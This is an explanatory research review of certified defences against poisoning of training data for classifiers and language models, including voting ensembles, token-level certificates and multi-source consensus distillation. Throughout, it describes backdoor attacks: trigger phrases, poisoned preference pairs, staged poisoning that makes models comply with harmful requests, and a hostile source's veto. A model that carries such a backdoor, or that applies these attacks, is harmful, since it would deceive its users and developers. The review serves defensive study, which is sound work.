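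*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the votes for labels that have no chance of winning. Suppose 22 of 50 models vote for "cat", 16 vote for "dog" and the other 12 are spread over eight labels, with at most two votes each. Cat's lead of six is enough to withstand two changes to the training data. In a run-off, all 50 models choose between cat and dog by picking the one they score higher. If nine of the 12 prefer cat, it wins 31 to 19, and the lead of 12 is enough to withstand five changes. The full certificate also has to rule out attacks on the first round, such as pushing cat into third place, but those would take more changes here.

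Adding a run-off to DPA or Finite Aggregation requires no extra training and raised the certified share by up to about five percentage points. On CIFAR-10 with 250 shards, training the DPA models took about three hours on one graphics processor, compared with 47 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16.

Rezaei and colleagues also report a gain of almost 28 points over Finite Aggregation, but little of it comes from the run-off. In that version, they replaced each shard's model with the average of 32 models trained with different random seeds, and adding the run-off improved the result by at most 3.7 points. A gain that large also appeared in only one CIFAR-10 setting. With 16 models per shard, the gain was less than eight points, and on the other datasets it never exceeded 14.

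A run-off changes nothing when the only options are refusing and complying, because the second round has the same two candidates as the first, though Finite Aggregation could still help.

Recent work continues to tighten the certificates. DPA assumes that one changed example can flip any model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead uses information from inside the models to calculate the worst-case effect of changed labels. Real attacks may do much less damage than the worst case. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), a vote among 20 small language models reduced one attack's success rate from 35.7% to 1.5%, even though the attacker manipulated 10% of the preference data.

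Scarce data remains a problem. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applied the method to networks of linked records where only some records have labels. When the attacker could change both labels and links, the data could be split into only about ten shards, and the method provided hardly any usable certificate against even one change.

Voting also takes a lot of computation, because every model has to process every request. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that such methods can require thousands of models, and potentially thousands of times as much data as a single classifier needs. The paper's own method certifies the training of a single model instead, but the paper acknowledges that voting works with larger models.

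Training a student model on the teachers' votes, as Papernot and colleagues do, could avoid running every voter for each request. Suppose the teachers vote without noise and the winning label leads by at least 2k + 1 votes on every example the student learns from. By DPA's proof, k changes to the teachers' data leave all those labels the same, so deterministic training produces the same student. This would protect the student's answer to every later request. But a smaller lead on even one example breaks the guarantee, and the unlabelled examples must come from a source the attacker cannot alter.

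### How much poison any defence can tolerate

Other defences might withstand far more changes than voting does, but there may be a limit that none can exceed. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes such a limit for each prediction. Let n be the smallest number of clean, randomly drawn examples from which some learner gets the prediction right with a fixed probability. The conjecture is that no defence trained on N examples can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned ones. With that many insertions and removals, an attacker who knows where the clean data comes from could reduce any learner to guessing.

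The simplest case proved is pure memorisation. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs with unrelated labels. A learner must see an input to know its label, so it needs on the order of n = 1,000 random examples. In a training set of N = 100,000, each input appears about 100 times, so an attacker can erase an input's correct label by changing about N/n = 100 examples.

They also prove it for two other simplified tasks. In one, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to learn each group's name. In the other, each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. All three proofs exclude learners that ignore their data, such as one that always gives the same answer and happens to be right.

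A more general argument supports the conjecture without proving it. Suppose two possible data sources require different predictions, and the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most δ, where δ is small and is the largest such difference. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell the sources apart. An attacker can make N examples from one source look like examples from the other by changing about δN of them. As δ shrinks, the learner therefore needs more clean data, while the attacker needs to change fewer examples.

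If the conjecture is true, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Shards of n examples each are large enough for a good learner to be right more often than not. With N/n shards, a lead of half the votes withstands about N/(4n) changes. The remaining way to improve the defence is to find learners that need less data. Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this by training the shard models on automatically varied copies of their images. On CIFAR-10, the models then needed about half as much data for the same accuracy. With correspondingly more shards, the vote withstood about twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on a set of German traffic signs.

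They also examined an apparent counterexample, a defence based on nearest neighbours that withstood many more changes than DPA when low accuracy was acceptable. It compared images by features its designers had chosen in advance, which reduced the amount of data it needed. When DPA's models used the same features, DPA could guarantee stability against about as many changes.

The conjecture concerns attacks on a known target. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates how effective attacks are when they aim to raise the overall error rate. This matters less for refusals, because an attacker is likely to have a particular kind of request in mind.

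The formula suggests that more data can increase protection. If n stays the same and the dataset doubles, developers can create twice as many shards, and the vote withstands about twice as many changes. Souly and colleagues found no such benefit from ordinary training in their experiments.

Rare requests are the difficult case because n counts random examples from the whole training set, including those irrelevant to the prediction. Suppose only one in 100,000 fine-tuning prompts teaches a model to refuse a certain dangerous request, and no other data helps. A learner then needs on the order of 100,000 prompts to get even one that helps. Olmo 3 Instruct's fine-tuning set would contain about 20 such prompts, and if the conjecture holds, no defence could tolerate many more than 20 poisoned prompts. DP-SGD has a similar weakness.

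### Adding noise to the training labels

Rosenfeld (2020) describes another kind of vote in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*. Randomized smoothing originally defended against altered inputs by adding random noise to an input many times and taking the majority answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues applied the noise to the training labels instead. Each voter trains on all the examples, but each label has a fixed probability of being flipped.

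This works because, as in differential privacy, the noise limits the effect of changing any one label. If each label flips with probability 40%, changing one original label changes the probability of any particular noisy dataset by a factor of at most 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If 1% of the voters would give the wrong answer on clean data, an attacker who flips nine labels can raise that share to at most 1.5⁹ × 1%, or about 38%, so the majority is still right.

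Training thousands of networks on noisy labels would be impractical, so Rosenfeld uses a linear classifier on fixed features. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of the training labels, so a formula can bound the result of the vote and no voter has to be trained. In a test on telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, an undefended network did worse than guessing once an attacker had flipped 4% of the labels, while the smoothed classifier was still provably right on 75% of test images.

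Levine and Feizi did much better on the same task with an extremely coarse learner. They sorted the images into two clusters without using any labels, then counted each label as one vote on which cluster contained the 1s. The labels therefore determined only one bit of the classifier, and the unlabelled images determined the rest. The classifier was 95.5% accurate, and its answers stayed the same after any 5,952 label flips, which is 45.8% of the training set. This worked because the two digits already form separate clusters, but one bit is not enough when the classifier has to learn a finer distinction from the labels.

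Label noise protects only against changed labels. Related methods train each voter on a random subset of the examples, which also protects against insertions, but they must estimate the result of the vote from a limited number of models. Wang and colleagues' paper on Finite Aggregation compared published results for CIFAR-10 when ten images are poisoned. DPA certified correct answers on more than 46% of test images, while the random methods did so on less than 40%. The random certificates also had a 0.1% chance of error, and such errors accumulate as a system makes more predictions.

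### Unchanged predictions and correct ones

All of these certificates guarantee that a prediction stays the same, even if it is wrong. If 50 models vote unanimously to comply with a dangerous request, the certificate is as strong as it would be for a unanimous refusal. The accuracy figures above could count only correct answers because the researchers had the right labels, whereas a deployed system has only the winning answer's lead in the vote.

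Robustly reliable learning, which Balcan, Blum, Hanneke and Sharma introduced in 2022, certifies that a prediction is correct. The learner may decline to answer, but any answer it gives is correct if the attacker stays within a stated budget and the true rule belongs to a class of rules chosen in advance.

For example, suppose requests have a danger score from 1 to 10, and the true rule is to refuse every request at or above some cutoff. The training data has one request at each whole number, labeled "answer" for 1 to 5 and "refuse" for 6 to 10. If the attacker has corrupted at most one example, the true rule disagrees with at most one label, so the cutoff must be above 4 and no higher than 7. A request that scores 8 is above every possible cutoff, so refusing it is correct. A request that scores 5.5 is above some possible cutoffs and below others, so the learner chooses neither label.

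When the class of rules is very flexible, rules that fit the data will disagree about almost any new input, so the learner can hardly ever answer. In *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learning*, Blum and Saless (2026) address this with a learner that certifies its answer is correct if the true rule is no more complex than a stated level. For some settings, they also give algorithms that produce these certificates much faster than retraining for each new input.

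These guarantees depend on assumptions about the true rule. The assumption is easy to state for a danger score with a single cutoff, but nobody has written down a class of rules that is sure to contain the right policy for refusing requests in ordinary language. DPA's certificate needs no such assumption because it does not certify which answer is right.

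## Certificates for the words a language model produces

A voting certificate protects a single label, such as "refuse" or "comply", but a chatbot's answer is a sequence of tokens. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, by Ghitu and Wicker, extends the method to generated text and measures how much of an answer it can protect.

### Why a vote on whole answers fails

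Treating each complete answer as a label can leave nothing to certify, even when the models agree on what matters. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 answers of just ten tokens, and 20 models that all refuse a request may well word their refusals in 20 different ways. Each answer then gets one vote, so no answer has a lead to certify.

Voting on each token separately creates a different problem because a model chooses each token based on the ones before it. If an attacker changes an opening "Sorry" to "Sure", the votes that would have followed "Sorry" no longer apply to the rest of the answer. A certificate for the tenth token therefore has to account for possible changes to the first nine.

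### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker define two properties of generated text, stability and validity. A token is stable against k changes if altering up to k training examples cannot replace it with another token. Validity concerns a harmful phrase specified in advance. The phrase's i-th token is valid against k changes if altering up to k training examples cannot make the model produce it after the prompt and the first i − 1 tokens of the phrase.

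If poisoning changes the start of the clean model's answer from "Sorry, I can't help" to "I can't help", the text is not stable, although the model still refuses. Validity for the phrase "Sure, here is" fails only if poisoning could make the model start or continue that phrase. Validity is therefore closer to what we want from a safe model, but it requires a list of phrases to exclude.

As in the basic voting certificate, adding or removing an example counts as one change and rewriting one counts as two.

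### Targeted Partition Aggregation

For stability, the ordinary voting certificate is enough, because an attacker who wants any change at all only has to lift the runner-up above the winner. To make the models produce one particular token, the attacker must lift that token above all its rivals, which usually takes more changes. Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA) calculates the minimum as follows:

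1. Count the votes for every token.
2. Move one vote from the leading rival to the attacker's token.
3. Repeat. When two or more rivals tie for the lead, take votes from each of them in turn.
4. Stop when the attacker's token has more votes than any other. No attack with fewer changes can succeed.

The proof relies on the fact that one corrupted model can at most move one vote from a rival token to the attacker's token. Taking each vote from the current leader lowers the number of votes the attacker needs, and any other order wastes some moves.

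Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of an answer. "Sorry" gets 12 votes, "I" gets 5 and "Sure" gets 3. Ties are broken against the attacker.

| Attacker's token | Votes at the start | Changes ruled out | Result with one more change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (the easiest change) | 5 | up to 3 | "I" wins 9 to 8 |
| "Sure" | 3 | up to 4 | "Sure" wins 8 to 7 |
| "Here" | 0 | up to 6 | "Here" has 7, the others at most 5 |

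So the first word is stable against three changes. The answer is safe against four changes if "Sure" is the only dangerous opening, and against six if "Here" is the only one.

In this vote, comparing the attacker's token with the winner alone would give the same numbers. TPA gives a larger certificate when there are two strong rivals. If two tokens have 9 votes each, a third has 2 and the attacker's token has none, five changes are enough to overtake one of the leaders, but the other still has 9. The attacker needs seven changes to overtake both, so TPA certifies that an attack with six changes will fail, while the simpler comparison certifies this for only four.

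### Sequences, phrases and several prompts

To certify a sequence, all the models vote on the first token, add the winner to the text and vote on the next. Models that voted for a different token also continue from the winner. If the first three tokens are stable against six, three and four changes to the training data, the whole three-token sequence is stable against three changes, the smallest of the three numbers. With at most three changes, the first token stays the same, so the models vote on the second token from the same text as before, and likewise for the third.

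Ghitu and Wicker use the same minimum for harmful phrases, which is stricter than necessary if the aim is only to prevent the complete phrase. An attacker has to win the vote on every token to produce all of "mix bleach with ammonia", so the token that is hardest for the attacker to win could be enough to rule out the phrase. Their certificate rules out every token of the phrase, even when the model has already produced the words before it.

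This procedure is slow because every model has to wait for the others after each token. Alternatively, each model can write several tokens by itself, and the models then vote on the whole phrase as one label. Longer phrases require fewer rounds of voting, but they split the votes among different wordings, which reduces the winner's lead. With phrases of five tokens, Ghitu and Wicker obtained guarantees similar to those for single tokens, with about a fifth of the computation for harmful phrases.

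Later phrases in an answer were more stable than the first two. Ghitu and Wicker read the answers and found that well-aligned models tended to settle into standard refusals, such as an apology followed by "I can't help you with that". This is encouraging for refusals, where a wide lead matters more than variety. But they also found that the effect grows as shards get smaller, and models that give the same stock reply because they have learned too little are not very useful.

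A third extension covers several prompts at once. The attacker must choose which models to corrupt before the prompts arrive, and the best choice for one prompt may be poor for another. Suppose five models vote on three requests. Models 1, 2 and 3 refuse the first, models 3, 4 and 5 refuse the second, models 1, 2 and 4 refuse the third, and the rest comply. Corrupting one model can overturn any of these refusals, so none of them has a certificate of its own. But no model belongs to all three majorities, so at least one refusal survives whichever model the attacker corrupts.

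For larger cases, Ghitu and Wicker use integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to search for the attacker's best choice. The resulting collective certificate gives the share of prompts that must survive the attack but doesn't identify them, so it is of little help against an attacker who cares about only one prompt.

### Choosing a tool with 500 models

The largest test concerned agents that call external tools such as a search engine. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples involving 150 tools into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters, on each. They counted a call as harmful if it went to any tool other than the one the vote had chosen.

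The median certified radius, the smallest number of changes that could alter the result, was 249. That is almost the maximum, since 250 changes can turn even a unanimous vote of 500 models into a tie. The models therefore agreed almost completely on half of the test prompts. The vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning, so models can learn something from shards of 100 examples. Measuring how much accuracy is lost by splitting the data would require a comparison with one model trained on all 50,000 examples.

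A third of the choices were wrong, and the certificates cover those too. All 500 models start from the same weights and are trained on only 100 examples each, so some of their agreement may come from the original model rather than the training data.

Running the models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel on enough processors would cut the time to 0.3 seconds but would not reduce the total computation. When Ghitu and Wicker trained only the last three layers of each model, so that the models could share the computation in the earlier layers, answers came about six times faster, but the median radius fell to 163 and accuracy to 54%.

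This task is close to ordinary classification, because the models choose from a fixed list of tools. Free text is harder.

### Preference tuning with 20 models

Ghitu and Wicker also tested answers to ordinary prompts, using HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. The dataset has 160,800 training pairs, and the preferred answers average 57 words (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024, *PoisonBench*). Ghitu and Wicker divided the data into 20 shards and tuned three small models on each shard with DPO. The models drew their tokens at random with a low temperature, so the guarantee requires fixed random seeds, without which votes could change even if no data were poisoned.

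The table gives the share of prompts whose first token is certain to stay the same after k changes, and the average number of tokens from the start of the answer that are certain to stay the same.

| Model | Vote | First token, k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 9 | Stable tokens, k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | plain | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% | 6.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| OLMo-1B | run-off | 100% | 96.3% | 62.0% | 8.1 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
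| Gemma2-2B | plain | 86.3% | 45.2% | 9.6% | 5.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma2-2B | run-off | 100% | 90.6% | 42.4% | 8.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | plain | 91.8% | 67.4% | 22.5% | 6.3 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | run-off | 100% | 94.8% | 53.9% | 8.0 | 4.5 | 1.3 |

Twenty models can withstand at most about nine changes to their training data. Run-off voting helped far more here than on images, where it added about five percentage points. This is probably because an answer can begin in many ways, so more first-round votes go to tokens that cannot win.

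Even with a run-off and only one changed training example, the guarantee covers about eight tokens, or perhaps six words of an answer that might have 57. With nine changed examples, it covers about one token.

The results were better for harmful phrases. For each prompt, Ghitu and Wicker treated one of the dataset's two answers as the unsafe text to exclude. They then gave the models the beginning of that text and calculated whether poisoning could make the models continue it.

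| Model | Unsafe answer cannot begin, k = 5 | k = 9 | Unsafe tokens excluded, k = 1 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 99.1% | 54.8% | 20.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 98.5% | 26.2% | 20.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 95.6% | 38.6% | 25.4 | 8.6 |

Some of this advantage comes from the attacker's harder task, which is now to produce one particular text instead of any different one. The texts are also only a rough stand-in for harm. Annotators judged some of the pairs on helpfulness, so an answer that counts as unsafe in this test may just be less useful.

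Ghitu and Wicker report much higher figures for the collective certificate over batches of 100 prompts. With nine changes, it guaranteed that the model could not begin the unsafe answer on 99.0% of prompts for OLMo, 95.5% for Gemma and 92.6% for Qwen.

These collective figures look too high. An attacker who corrupts nine of the 20 models controls nine votes on every prompt, so the unsafe token wins unless at least nine of the other 11 models agree on an alternative. The individual certificates for Gemma leave 34% of prompts open to an attack with seven changes. On most of those prompts, corrupting nine models at random would usually be enough, so a good choice of nine should break at least a fifth of all prompts at once. That would put the collective figure for Gemma below 80%. The stability test fits this calculation better, because the collective certificate gave almost no improvement there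 at nine changes.

### A practical attack

Ghitu and Wicker tested voting against a realistic attack from Fu and colleagues. The attack rewrites preferred answers to mention a target name or topic, such as Tesla or immigration, and adds the trigger "What do you think?" to the prompts. It succeeds to the extent that the trigger makes the model mention the target more often.

They poisoned about 10% of the preference data and compared one model trained on all of it with a vote among 20 models. Voting reduced the attack's success rate for every model, target and temperature they tried. The highest rate for a single model was 48.9%, for OLMo-1B with Tesla as the target, and voting lowered it to 5.7%. For Qwen1.5-4B with immigration as the target, the rate fell from 40.5% to 2.9%.

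The certificate cannot explain this result, because it covers only nine changes and ten percent of the data is about 16,000 pairs. If the poisoned pairs were spread evenly over the shards, each of the 20 models trained on the same share of poisoned pairs as the single model.

Two other explanations are plausible. First, a majority vote may suppress whatever the models do only some of the time. If each model mentions Tesla in a third of its answers, and at different points in the text, a majority will rarely choose the word at the same moment. Second, the voters may have learned the backdoor less well because each was trained for less time. Ghitu and Wicker kept the total amount of training equal, so each voter received 250 update steps while the single model received 5,000. Training a single model for 250 steps on one shard would help distinguish the two explanations.

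The attack is also only loosely related to safety. Mentioning a brand requires an unusual word somewhere in an answer, whereas complying with a dangerous request changes the whole answer from its first words. Voting might protect refusals just as well, but this experiment didn't measure that.

### Supervised and preference tuning

The certificates for supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning are hard to compare because the two tests differ in their tasks, data and number of shards. The results for supervised fine-tuning look stronger. Its median tool choice came close to the largest radius that 500 models allow, while fewer than half of the first tokens after preference tuning reached the limit for 20 models under plain voting. But choosing from a list of tools leaves much less room for disagreement than choosing how to begin an answer.

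A certificate measures how far the models agree, but not how strongly a real poisoned example affects them. Experiments that measured this effect directly often found supervised fine-tuning easier to poison than preference tuning. When Fu and colleagues moved their attack from preference tuning to supervised fine-tuning, its average success rate on the model Phi-2 rose from 3.6% to 86.4%, and the other models they tested were similarly vulnerable.

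*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) suggests a reason. In one experiment, two models were trained on preference pairs, 10% of which favored answers with a negative view of AI when the prompt touched on the subject. This preference only partly carried over to the answers the models wrote. DPO rewards a model for rating one answer above another, which it can do without becoming likely to write the preferred answer, whereas supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the poisoned text.

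Preference tuning is not always harder to poison, however. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports that poisoning 2% of the preference pairs made a 1.7-billion-parameter model comply with every harmful test request that contained the trigger. Preference tuning on clean data deactivated the backdoor introduced during supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning, the later stage, can therefore matter more, even if each poisoned example has a weaker effect there.

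### What the certificates leave out

The certificates cover only the data in the shards, so they give no protection against a backdoor already in the model that all the voters start from. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* shows that poison in an earlier stage can also reduce the amount of poison a later attack needs. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave an attack success rate of 92.8%. Poisoning 1% of the pairs gave a success rate of 100% if the attacker had also poisoned 0.5% of the earlier refusal examples, about 22 out of 4,500. When reinforcement learning with a reward model replaced DPO, neither poison had much effect alone, but together they worked on the larger models.

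The number of changes covered is also tiny compared with the dataset, at nine out of 160,800 preference pairs (0.006%). Covering 250 insertions would take 501 models, leaving each with only about 320 preference pairs.

Certificates that cover only the first few words of an answer may be more useful for refusals than their length suggests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training changes a model's predictions mainly for the first few tokens of an answer. If a model begins with "I cannot", the rest of the answer is much more likely to be safe, even when the model has had no safety training. A certificate for the opening words would then cover the point where the model starts to refuse or comply. But the tendency to continue safely has only been observed in existing models, not guaranteed, and an attacker could train a model to apologise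 first and then give the dangerous instructions.

For longer answers, validity is the more useful property. Its main weakness is that it covers only the listed phrases, so a certificate that excludes "mix bleach with ammonia" does not exclude "combine ammonia with bleach". It also covers only the positions that were checked, so a phrase excluded at the start of an answer could still appear after a harmless first sentence. Listing more phrases and checking more positions helps, but an attacker needs only one wording that the developers missed, and each additional check requires another round of votes.

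The published percentages come from ordinary prompts. On a prompt with a trigger, the poisoned models may have a much smaller lead or already agree on the wrong answer. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the open problems.

These methods help little when a whole source is bad. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) addresses that case by comparing models trained on different sources. One variant also recognises agreement expressed in different words.

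## Keeping only what models from different sources agree on

A certificate that covers nine changed examples, or even 250, doesn't help when one supplier delivers 10,000 bad ones. If developers spread that supplier's data at random over 20 shards, each shard receives about 500 bad examples. All 20 models can learn the same unwanted behaviour and vote unanimously for it. If developers instead keep each supplier's data in a single shard, the bad examples affect only one model, and developers can look for behaviour that only this model shows.

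### Why the sources should stay separate

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) proved that this separation matters in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*. If one of four sources is corrupt and developers merge all the data before training, then for any training method there are tasks on which the model's error exceeds 4% with probability above 5%. This holds however much data the sources supply, and even for tasks that some rule could solve without error.

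If developers keep the sources separate, fewer than half are corrupt, and each supplies enough data, they can bring the error as close as they like to the lowest possible. If the share of corrupt sources stays the same, some error can remain however many sources they add, until each source supplies more data.

The method behind this result compares the sources in pairs. Two sources are close if every candidate rule has nearly the same average loss on both. Developers keep a source only if it is close to at least half of the others, and train on the remaining data. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) instead compares each source with a small dataset that the developer trusts, so honest sources need not be a majority.

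The pairwise comparison assumes that all honest sources draw from the same distribution, which is rarely true of text from different suppliers. It also compares average losses, so it can miss a backdoor. If losses lie between 0 and 1, altering 250 of a source's 100,000 examples changes any rule's average loss on that source by at most 0.25 percentage points, so the source still looks like the others.

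### One teacher per source

Narang and colleagues compare what the sources teach a model instead of comparing the data. Their method, Multi-Source Consensus Distillation (MSCD), has three stages:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model, called a teacher, on each source.
2. Write a new answer to every prompt in the sources, one token at a time. All the teachers see the same prompt and the same text so far, and a consensus rule combines their probabilities for the next token.
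3. Discard the original answers and fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model, called the student, on the new ones.

Users talk only to the student, so MSCD doesn't have to run several models for every request. It assumes that developers know which source each example came from, and that more sources teach the wanted behaviour than teach any one unwanted behaviour.

A simpler method would be to train one model on all the data with a penalty for straying from any teacher. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Narang and colleagues prove that this penalty, on its own, only averages the teachers. The best compromise between two teachers is either the ordinary average of their probabilities or the geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1, depending on the direction of the divergence.

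Suppose the base model gives a harmful token a probability of 1%. One teacher raises this to 9% and the other leaves it at 1%. The ordinary average is 5%, and the geometric mean is at least 3%. Both averages shrink the first teacher's increase, but neither removes it, even though the second teacher made no change.

### The minimum rule and the base-relative rule

The minimum rule gives each token the lowest probability that any teacher assigns to it, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. In the example above, the harmful token gets 1% before rescaling.

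The base-relative rule is based on how each teacher changed the base model's token probabilities. If every teacher raised a token's probability, the rule raises it by the smallest increase. If every teacher lowered it, the rule lowers it by the smallest decrease. If some teachers raised it and others lowered it, or any teacher left it unchanged, the rule keeps the base model's probability. It then rescales the probabilities in the same way.

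Narang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C. Each cell gives their probabilities in that order.

| | Both teachers raise A | The teachers disagree on every token |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 |
| Teacher 1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.05, 0.92, 0.03 |
| Teacher 2 | 0.38, 0, 0.62 | 0.15, 0.05, 0.80 |
| Minimum rule | 1, 0, 0 | 0.38, 0.38, 0.23 |
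| Base-relative rule | 0.30, 0.23, 0.47 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 |

In the middle column, only A has a nonzero probability under both teachers, so the minimum rule always chooses it. The base-relative rule also raises A, from 0.10 to 0.38, but keeps 0.30 for B and 0.60 for C. These scores add up to 1.28, and rescaling them to sum to 1 lowers A to 0.30. If A is the behaviour we want, the minimum rule teaches it better.

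In the last column, teacher 1 strongly favours B and teacher 2 gives it only 5%. The minimum rule's scores are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.03, and rescaling lifts B to 38%. So when the teachers have little in common, a low probability from one teacher only weakly suppresses an option under the minimum rule. The base-relative rule returns exactly to the base model's probabilities, which is safer if the base model is clean but can restore a backdoor if the base model already contains one.

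With two teachers, the base-relative score before rescaling is the median of the base model's probability and the two teachers' probabilities. One bad teacher therefore can't push the score outside the range between the other two values.

### Jokes, animals and medical advice

Narang and colleagues tested MSCD on sources that taught one wanted behaviour together with unwanted ones. In the simplest test, two sources taught a model to end its answers with a joke, but one also taught it to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". The student trained with the minimum rule ended 301 of 320 answers with a joke and never used either prefix.

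Next they hid the unwanted behaviour. The sources combined the joke examples with number lists from a model instructed to prefer pandas or eagles, as in subliminal learning. The student trained with the base-relative rule added the joke to 86% of its answers. It named pandas in 5.15% of answers, compared with 4.6% for the base model, and eagles slightly less often than the base model. The total excess was therefore 0.55 percentage points, small enough to be chance.

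The test most relevant to safety combined a useful skill with harmful advice. All the teachers learned from the same 1,122 examples to classify what a user wants from a short command. Some also learned bad medical advice, and the others learned good answers to the same medical questions. Each bad teacher gave bad advice in about half of its own answers. The table shows how many of 80 medical answers were bad when one, two or three of the four teachers were bad.

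| Method | One bad teacher | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training one model on all the data | 17 | 19 | 34 |
| Averaging the teachers' adapters | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| Minimum rule | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Base-relative rule | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Student trained with the base-relative rule | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The students therefore gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5% of answers. They classified 86.4% to 87.5% of commands correctly, compared with 65.8% for the base model. The other methods in the table were about as accurate, so removing the bad advice barely reduced accuracy here.

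A single good teacher was enough because both rules require unanimity. The clean base model also helped, because the base-relative rule falls back on it and it gave bad advice in only one of 80 answers.

Agreement was easier to find in this test than it would be in real procurement, because all the teachers learned the useful skill from identical examples. Teachers of the same kind were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed. Independent suppliers would teach a skill in different ways.

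Another test used separate portions of the data, with five bad teachers and one good one. The base-relative rule gave 5 bad answers out of 320, compared with 28 for a model trained on all the data. Its student did worse, with 12 bad answers, and the share of answers ending in the shared joke fell from 78% to 63%. So training a student doesn't always preserve the benefits of consensus, though Narang and colleagues note that other differences between the two runs may have contributed.

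They also tried the rules on larger models that they couldn't fine-tune, so they used instructions in the prompt to create the animal preferences. The instructions made GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct name the chosen animals 64 to 75 percentage points more often, and the base-relative rule cut this increase to 2.3 points. This supports the rule but doesn't test it against changes in training data, because the preferences came from the prompt.

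### When only some sources teach a behaviour

Requiring unanimity also removes useful behaviour that one source leaves out. Narang and colleagues trained four teachers, three of which learned to add the joke. The minimum rule produced the joke in none of 128 answers. In a separate test where all eight teachers had learned it, the rule kept the joke in 117 of 128 answers, so the number of teachers did not cause the loss.

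A quorum of three relaxes the requirement that all four teachers agree. Each token gets the third-highest of the teachers' probabilities, so three teachers can establish a behaviour without the fourth. This restored the joke in 104 of 128 answers, and the student trained on the results added it to 115. Neither the combined teachers nor the student used any of the prefixes that single sources had taught.

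The same quorum let harmful advice through once enough teachers shared it. In the medical test, bad answers rose from 1 to 13 to 36 out of 80 as the number of bad teachers went from one to two to three. The quorum should be larger than the number of sources that teach any one harm, but no larger than the number that teach the benefit. Developers have to guess both numbers, because they don't know in advance which harms to look for.

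This matters for refusals because examples of them may appear in only a few sources. Only three of the 22 datasets behind Olmo 3 Instruct's fine-tuning supply its safety prompts. If each dataset trained one teacher and the student learned only what all the teachers agreed on, the student might never learn to refuse.

A hostile source could also use its veto deliberately. Suppose the honest teachers open their answer to a dangerous request with "Sorry" 99% of the time and "Sure" 1% of the time, and a hostile teacher does the reverse. The minimum rule gives both words a score of 0.01, so after rescaling each has a 50% chance. The base-relative rule would leave the base model's behaviour unchanged, which is safe only if the base model already refuses. Narang and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

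Different sources may also express the same behaviour in different words. When one teacher introduced its joke with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", the minimum rule kept either label in only 5 of 128 answers. In semantic smoothing, each teacher generates a few short continuations, and a separate model measures how similar they are in meaning. When two teachers' continuations are similar enough, smoothing raises each teacher's probability for the first token of the other's continuation. This increased the number of answers with either label from 5 to 111.

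When a draft began with a label, the software discarded the rest, so it only had to detect that "joke" and "humor" are related. Comparing medical advice would be much harder. "Take it with alcohol" and "never take it with alcohol" share most of their words, and a similarity measure that treated them as equivalent would count the correct advice as support for the wrong advice.

### Agreement on whole answers

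MSCD comes with no proof that a bad source cannot affect the student. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a method that has a guarantee but sometimes gives no answer. It takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, it picks a model at random, has it write a complete answer, and accepts the answer with probability

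(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it) / (average of all k probabilities).

If it accepts nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose two of three models are safe, and a backdoor makes the third write a particular harmful answer half the time. The safe models would each write that answer once in a million attempts. The method would then accept it with a probability of about 0.000001/0.167, or six in a million. If all three models give an ordinary answer the same probability, the method always accepts it.

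The proof is short. The chance of producing a given answer in one round is the average of all k probabilities times the acceptance probability, which equals the average of the s lowest probabilities. That can't exceed the average for any s models, including the safest ones. Adding up over all harmful answers and R rounds gives

risk of a harmful answer ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

The guarantee holds however much data an attacker corrupts, as long as any resulting backdoor is in at most k − s of the models. If each model were trained on data from a different source, the guarantee would hold with up to k − s corrupt sources, although Kalai and colleagues did not train their models this way.

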